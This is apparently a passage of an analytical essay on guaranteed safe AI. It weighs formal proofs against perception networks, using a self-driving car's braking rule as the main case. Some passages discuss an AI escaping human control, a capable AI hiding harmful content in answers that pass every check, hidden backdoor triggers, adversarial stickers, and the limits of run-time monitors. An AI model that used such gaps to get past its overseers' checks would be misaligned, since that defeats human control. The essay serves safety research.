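Dalrymple and colleagues defend the value of theory with an example from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of structures later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers can calculate the load on a beam from well-tested physical laws, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network will respond to unfamiliar images.

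They also argue that AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. An AI system that escapes human control needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan it might try. The system's own world model may also be a network that nobody can interpret.

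Bloomfield and Rushby have a more specific objection to hybrids. A symbolic program can draw valid conclusions, but they are only as good as its premises, which may come from an informal model that nobody has validated. The rules in 1980s expert systems seemed reasonable individually but could contradict each other or leave gaps. There is also no strong reason to believe that a learned component will handle new cases correctly. They write that the strengths of the two approaches seem complementary, but that this "does not assuage their assurance problems".

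The criticism of premises is fair for a planner with many interacting rules, like the one in Uber's test car. It is weaker for the braking rule, whose main premise is a stopping distance that engineers can measure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that conventional software can check a car's actions if it has a correct picture of the surroundings, but they deny that anyone can yet provide assurance that the picture is correct. This is why they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

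### A sound model of a fallible network

The 2025 reply concedes that no model matches the world perfectly, but argues that a model only needs to be sound. A sound model allows everything the real system can do, and may allow more. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 even if it can't predict the exact temperature.

This works well for the car's brakes. If engineers don't know how wet the road will be, they can assume that full braking slows the car by only 4 metres per second squared. The stopping distance from 20 metres per second then rises from 25 to 50 metres, so the car has to brake much earlier, but the proof now covers every road on which the brakes can slow the car at least that quickly. For quantities with known physical limits, this is a good answer to Dickson's point about starting conditions.

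Perception errors don't have such limits. Engineers can allow for overestimates with a larger margin. If the network may overestimate distances by up to 20 metres, a margin slightly above 21 metres is enough at 20 metres per second. But no margin helps if the network misses the obstacle. Unless engineers can rule out misses, a sound model has to include "no obstacle" as a possible output for every image, and they can't prove a car safe if it moves at all.

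Engineers need evidence about real images to get a more useful model. That evidence always adds an assumption, such as limited noise in the image or a representative sample, and if the assumption is false, the model may not be sound. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the problem has moved, though the new problem may be easier, because engineers can check whether a lens is clean but can't check every possible image.

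Some guarantees are also weaker than others. The 2025 reply distinguishes a firm upper limit on the probability of failure from an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. It acknowledges that the estimate can't be trusted at any given moment, because the calculation may have missed an important possibility. This happens when a network proposes a pedestrian only once in a million times.

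The reply's main example of a good simplified model is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. However, the reply notes that this approximation has no certified error limit. The example therefore supports the claim that simple models can be useful, but not that they are sound. The stakes are also low, since the robot only loses a point if it misjudges a ball.

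Another defence offered in the reply is run-time monitoring, in which the system switches to a more cautious backup if observations differ from the model's predictions. This is convincing for the brakes, because a car that slows by 3 metres per second squared when the model predicts at least 4 can detect the difference within a fraction of a second. Monitoring works less well for perception, where a consistent error causes no mismatch between observations and predictions.

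Advocates can fall back on a more modest argument, which Dalrymple and colleagues and the reply both make: every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes them explicit. A company that tests a car only by driving it also assumes that future roads will resemble the test roads, but may never say how much they can differ. If the limit is stated as 3.5 metres, engineers can test it and outsiders can dispute it. This is an advantage, provided that people who hear "proved safe" also hear about the limit.

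### When someone chooses the input

An average error rate describes how the network does on images a car comes across by chance. Suppose 1 in a million sticker patterns makes the network overlook an obstacle. Few drivers would encounter one by accident, but an attacker with a copy of the network who tries 3 million random patterns has a 95% chance of finding one. This would take 50 minutes at 1,000 patterns a second, and real attackers have much better methods than random search.

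The same sticker may then work in frame after frame, so the next image won't correct the error. Bloomfield and Rushby note that researchers have made overlays that cause a given network to misclassify any image. An attacker who has read the proof about the braking car will target the camera rather than the rule.

Dalrymple and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from such attacks. They argue that testing is inadequate without a strong guarantee, because testers may always miss an input that a more skilful opponent will find. They also point out that someone could hide a trigger in a network and make it cryptographically hard to detect. A worst-case proof solves this problem where one exists, because an attacker can't exceed a proven limit. But Bloomfield and Rushby find that methods for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and a robust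 network can still be wrong.

A guard with a different sensor gives more practical protection. A printed sticker that fools a camera's neural network doesn't change the distance that lidar measures, so an attacker has to fool the lidar as well, which is harder but not impossible.

A system can also run into perception errors because of its own planning, with no attacker involved. Suppose a car is looking for a gap to pull into, and all ten possible gaps are blocked. If the network misses 1% of obstacles independently, the chance that at least one gap looks free is

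1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%

The planner then chooses that gap because it looks free. A 1% error rate becomes a nearly 10% chance of a dangerous decision, and the chance grows with the number of options. The braking rule avoids this problem because it doesn't compare options, but the forward-looking car that Russell described to Ford would be more exposed to it.

Limiting the system's choices is one way to reduce this pressure. The 2025 reply suggests this for a related danger, that a highly capable AI could hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check. If the AI has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or refuse. This could work for a problem with a single solution, but a car usually has many acceptable ways to reach its destination.

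### One network or separate parts

A single end-to-end network can also make perception errors, so such errors alone aren't a reason to prefer it to a hybrid. A fair comparison should give both the same sensors and training data, and let engineers add the same guard to either.

The case for a single network draws on the "bitter lesson" of 2019, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a task. Hatfield-Dodds similarly doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. According to the 2025 reply, the lesson counts against hand-written rules of thumb but not against all symbolic methods, since developers can also use learning and search to build and check formal models. That is true of the tools, but developers still write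 the braking rule by hand and decide to pass it a single distance.

Reporting a single distance discards information. Suppose an image fits an obstacle at 25 metres and one at 60 metres equally well. A network trained to keep its average squared error low will report the middle value, 42.5 metres. At 20 metres per second, the rule doesn't brake until the estimate falls to 30 metres, so the car keeps going. If the obstacle is really at 25 metres, the car has just missed its last chance to stop. An end-to-end network can learn to brake when it receives an ambiguous image like this one.

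A fixed interface can also lose early cues. When a ball rolls out between parked cars, a child may follow. If the ball appears one second before the child, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has an extra 10 metres to react, more than the 6.25 metres it needs to stop. A core that receives only the positions of obstacles in its path can't use this warning. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that more sophisticated perception could detect dangers earlier and allow gentler responses than a simple guard.

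Engineers can widen the interface. The network could report "between 25 and 60 metres", and the core could act on the shorter distance. Engineers could also add a symbol for a ball in the road. But they have to specify and test what each new symbol guarantees, and they will never think of every useful cue.

In return, a hybrid makes faults easier to locate. After the Uber crash, for example, investigators could trace the failure to particular rules, which Uber then changed. An end-to-end network can also output a list of objects, as Waymo's large model does, but engineers need separate evidence that its actions depend on the list.

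The interface also lets engineers measure perception errors before anyone gets hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking lesser requirements that support the critical ones. For example, a car that must never hit pedestrians might also have to stay at least a metre away from them. If it often comes closer, something is wrong, even if it has never hit anyone. Engineers can track that distance for an end-to-end car too, but they can track the perception error separately only if the design has an explicit perception output.

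A proven core prevents only failures that begin in the core. Suppose that 80 of every 100 dangerous failures in an unproven hybrid begin in perception and 20 in the core. Perfecting the core would prevent the 20 and leave the 80. An end-to-end network with 25% fewer dangerous failures than the unproven hybrid would have 75, so it would be safer than the hybrid with a proven core.

But engineers would struggle to show this, because they would have to observe nearly 2,000 dangerous failures of each system before they could clearly distinguish a difference between 75 and 80 from chance. A proof can rule out the core's failures before the car drives, if its model of the car is right. So engineers may be able to say more about the less safe system. Anyone who wants the fewest crashes may reasonably prefer the end-to-end network, while a regulator who has to approve a car in advance may prefer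 the hybrid.

Developers can combine a verified guard with an end-to-end network as the main controller. In normal driving, the network can use every cue in the image. The guard still needs reliable perception, but only for the few quantities it checks. This seems a better use of a proof than forcing all driving decisions through a narrow interface.

### Proposals from 2026

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) describes a gradual move towards modular designs and away from the end-to-end ones that he says the autonomous-vehicle industry adopted early. Waymo moved in the opposite direction, from hand-written rules towards a large learned model. But Sifakis also has a technical reason to separate the parts, which is that standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward and so doesn't ensure that a system never breaks a safety rule.

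Sifakis considers linking raw sensor data to stored knowledge a central problem, and modularity doesn't solve it. A system has to recognise, for example, that a landscape covered in snow is still the same place, and work out which of the things it knows are relevant. He regards the general problem of deciding what matters in a situation as unresolved. He also writes that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, which AI components currently can't reach.

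His proposed design uses stored knowledge to check perception, for example by testing whether a pedestrian is in a plausible place. If something doesn't fit, the car raises a warning or discards the data. A warning is reasonable, but discarding the data could be fatal if the pedestrian is real.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating a symbolic description of the surroundings as a boundary for assurance, not as the truth. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", a perception module should give the evidence, the uncertainty, how long the observation remains valid, and the conditions in which it is reliable. If those conditions don't hold, the module should report "unknown" so that the core can slow down or hand over to a backup.

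This would fix some of the information loss in the braking example, and the proposal acknowledges that information can disappear at every boundary. But it is an agenda rather than a working system. A network that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow won't report "unknown", so engineers also have to test whether its stated uncertainty is accurate.

The proposal may spare developers from verifying the whole system again when they replace a network, provided the new one meets the same perception contract and the links between the parts still work as required. For the braking car, this saves repeating the proof about the rule, which took little effort. Developers still have to show that the new network meets the contract, which is most of the work.

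Chiatti and colleagues treat assurance as a matter of degree. Their scale runs from networks trained without stated requirements to networks whose design guarantees a requirement. In between, developers can penalise violations during training, or add a layer that gives forbidden combinations of outputs a probability of zero. Such a layer can prevent a network from reporting that a traffic light is both red and green, but it can't ensure that the reported colour is right.

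Their clearest success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and the proof checker Lean verifies them. A bad proposal wastes time but can't make a false theorem pass. The checker receives the problem in symbols, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an assumption about perception, although someone still has to translate the intended problem correctly. A car has no such checker for how it perceives the road. Chiatti and colleagues find assurance the most challenging of their four principles for industrial systems, but note that the lack of formal methods hasn't stopped companies from selling products.

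### From obstacles to harm

Russell's programme is ultimately about machines more powerful than people, which would need to respect concepts much less definite than distance. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, point out that "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while individual pixels carry too little meaning. They propose working at a level between the two, with objects, their relations and their paths. Engineers could then verify each part under stated assumptions about the others, since they can't feasibly verify everything at once. This suits a robot arm that mustn't touch anyone, but it leaves out harms that don't come from objects being in the wrong place.

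Dalrymple and colleagues include learned concepts in their own plans. They rank safety specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which captures everything people might want. Level 3 has hand-written requirements for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Level 4 has logical requirements in which neural networks define some of the human concepts, much as Xie and colleagues did with stop signs.

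The ranking reflects how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded. "Never exceed 30 kilometres per hour" is a Level 3 requirement, and a car needs only a speedometer to follow it. "Never pass within a metre of a pedestrian" covers more, but only if the network recognises pedestrians. A higher level can therefore require a larger assumption about perception.

That assumption is much harder to test for a concept such as harm. Engineers can check a distance estimate with a tape measure, but people disagree about whether some outcomes are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, including facts about the recipient. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what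 it believes.

Vagueness alone may not rule out a useful guarantee, because a perception contract could accept either answer in disputed cases and require the right one only where nearly everyone agrees. But the braking car has two other advantages that a harm detector lacks. Its error can be measured in metres, so engineers can add a few metres of margin. It also gets another image a twentieth of a second later, which gives it a chance to correct a mistake, whereas someone who has followed dangerous medical advice may be unable to undo the harm.

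Optimisation makes a network's errors more harmful. Suppose an AI system ranks plans for reaching a goal, and 10,000 harmful plans rank above every harmless one. A network checks each plan for harm and has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly approving each harmful one. On average, ten harmful plans pass, and the chance that at least one passes is about 99.995%. A system that picks the highest-ranked approved plan will therefore almost always pick a harmful one, even though the network rejects about 99.9% of harmful plans.

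Advocates can avoid the vague concept by using a stricter condition that is easier to check. The 2025 reply suggests that one could guarantee a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a cell through any protein on the surface of human cells. This would not require simulating a human body. The reply admits that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

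Hatfield-Dodds criticises an earlier proposal to verify that synthetic DNA is safe for people, estimating that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The cell-entry test requires much less, but it is sound only if scientists know all the relevant proteins and can predict how they interact. A machine that makes only DNA sequences on an approved list would be easier to verify, because a computer can compare two sequences exactly. People would still have to decide which sequences are safe enough for the list.

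The 2025 reply accepts limits of this kind. It describes guaranteed safe AI as unpromising for chatbots and less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, but more promising in areas that scientists understand well, such as managing electrical grids. A grid controller can get many of the values it needs from meters that engineers know how to calibrate, so its proof may not depend on a perception network.
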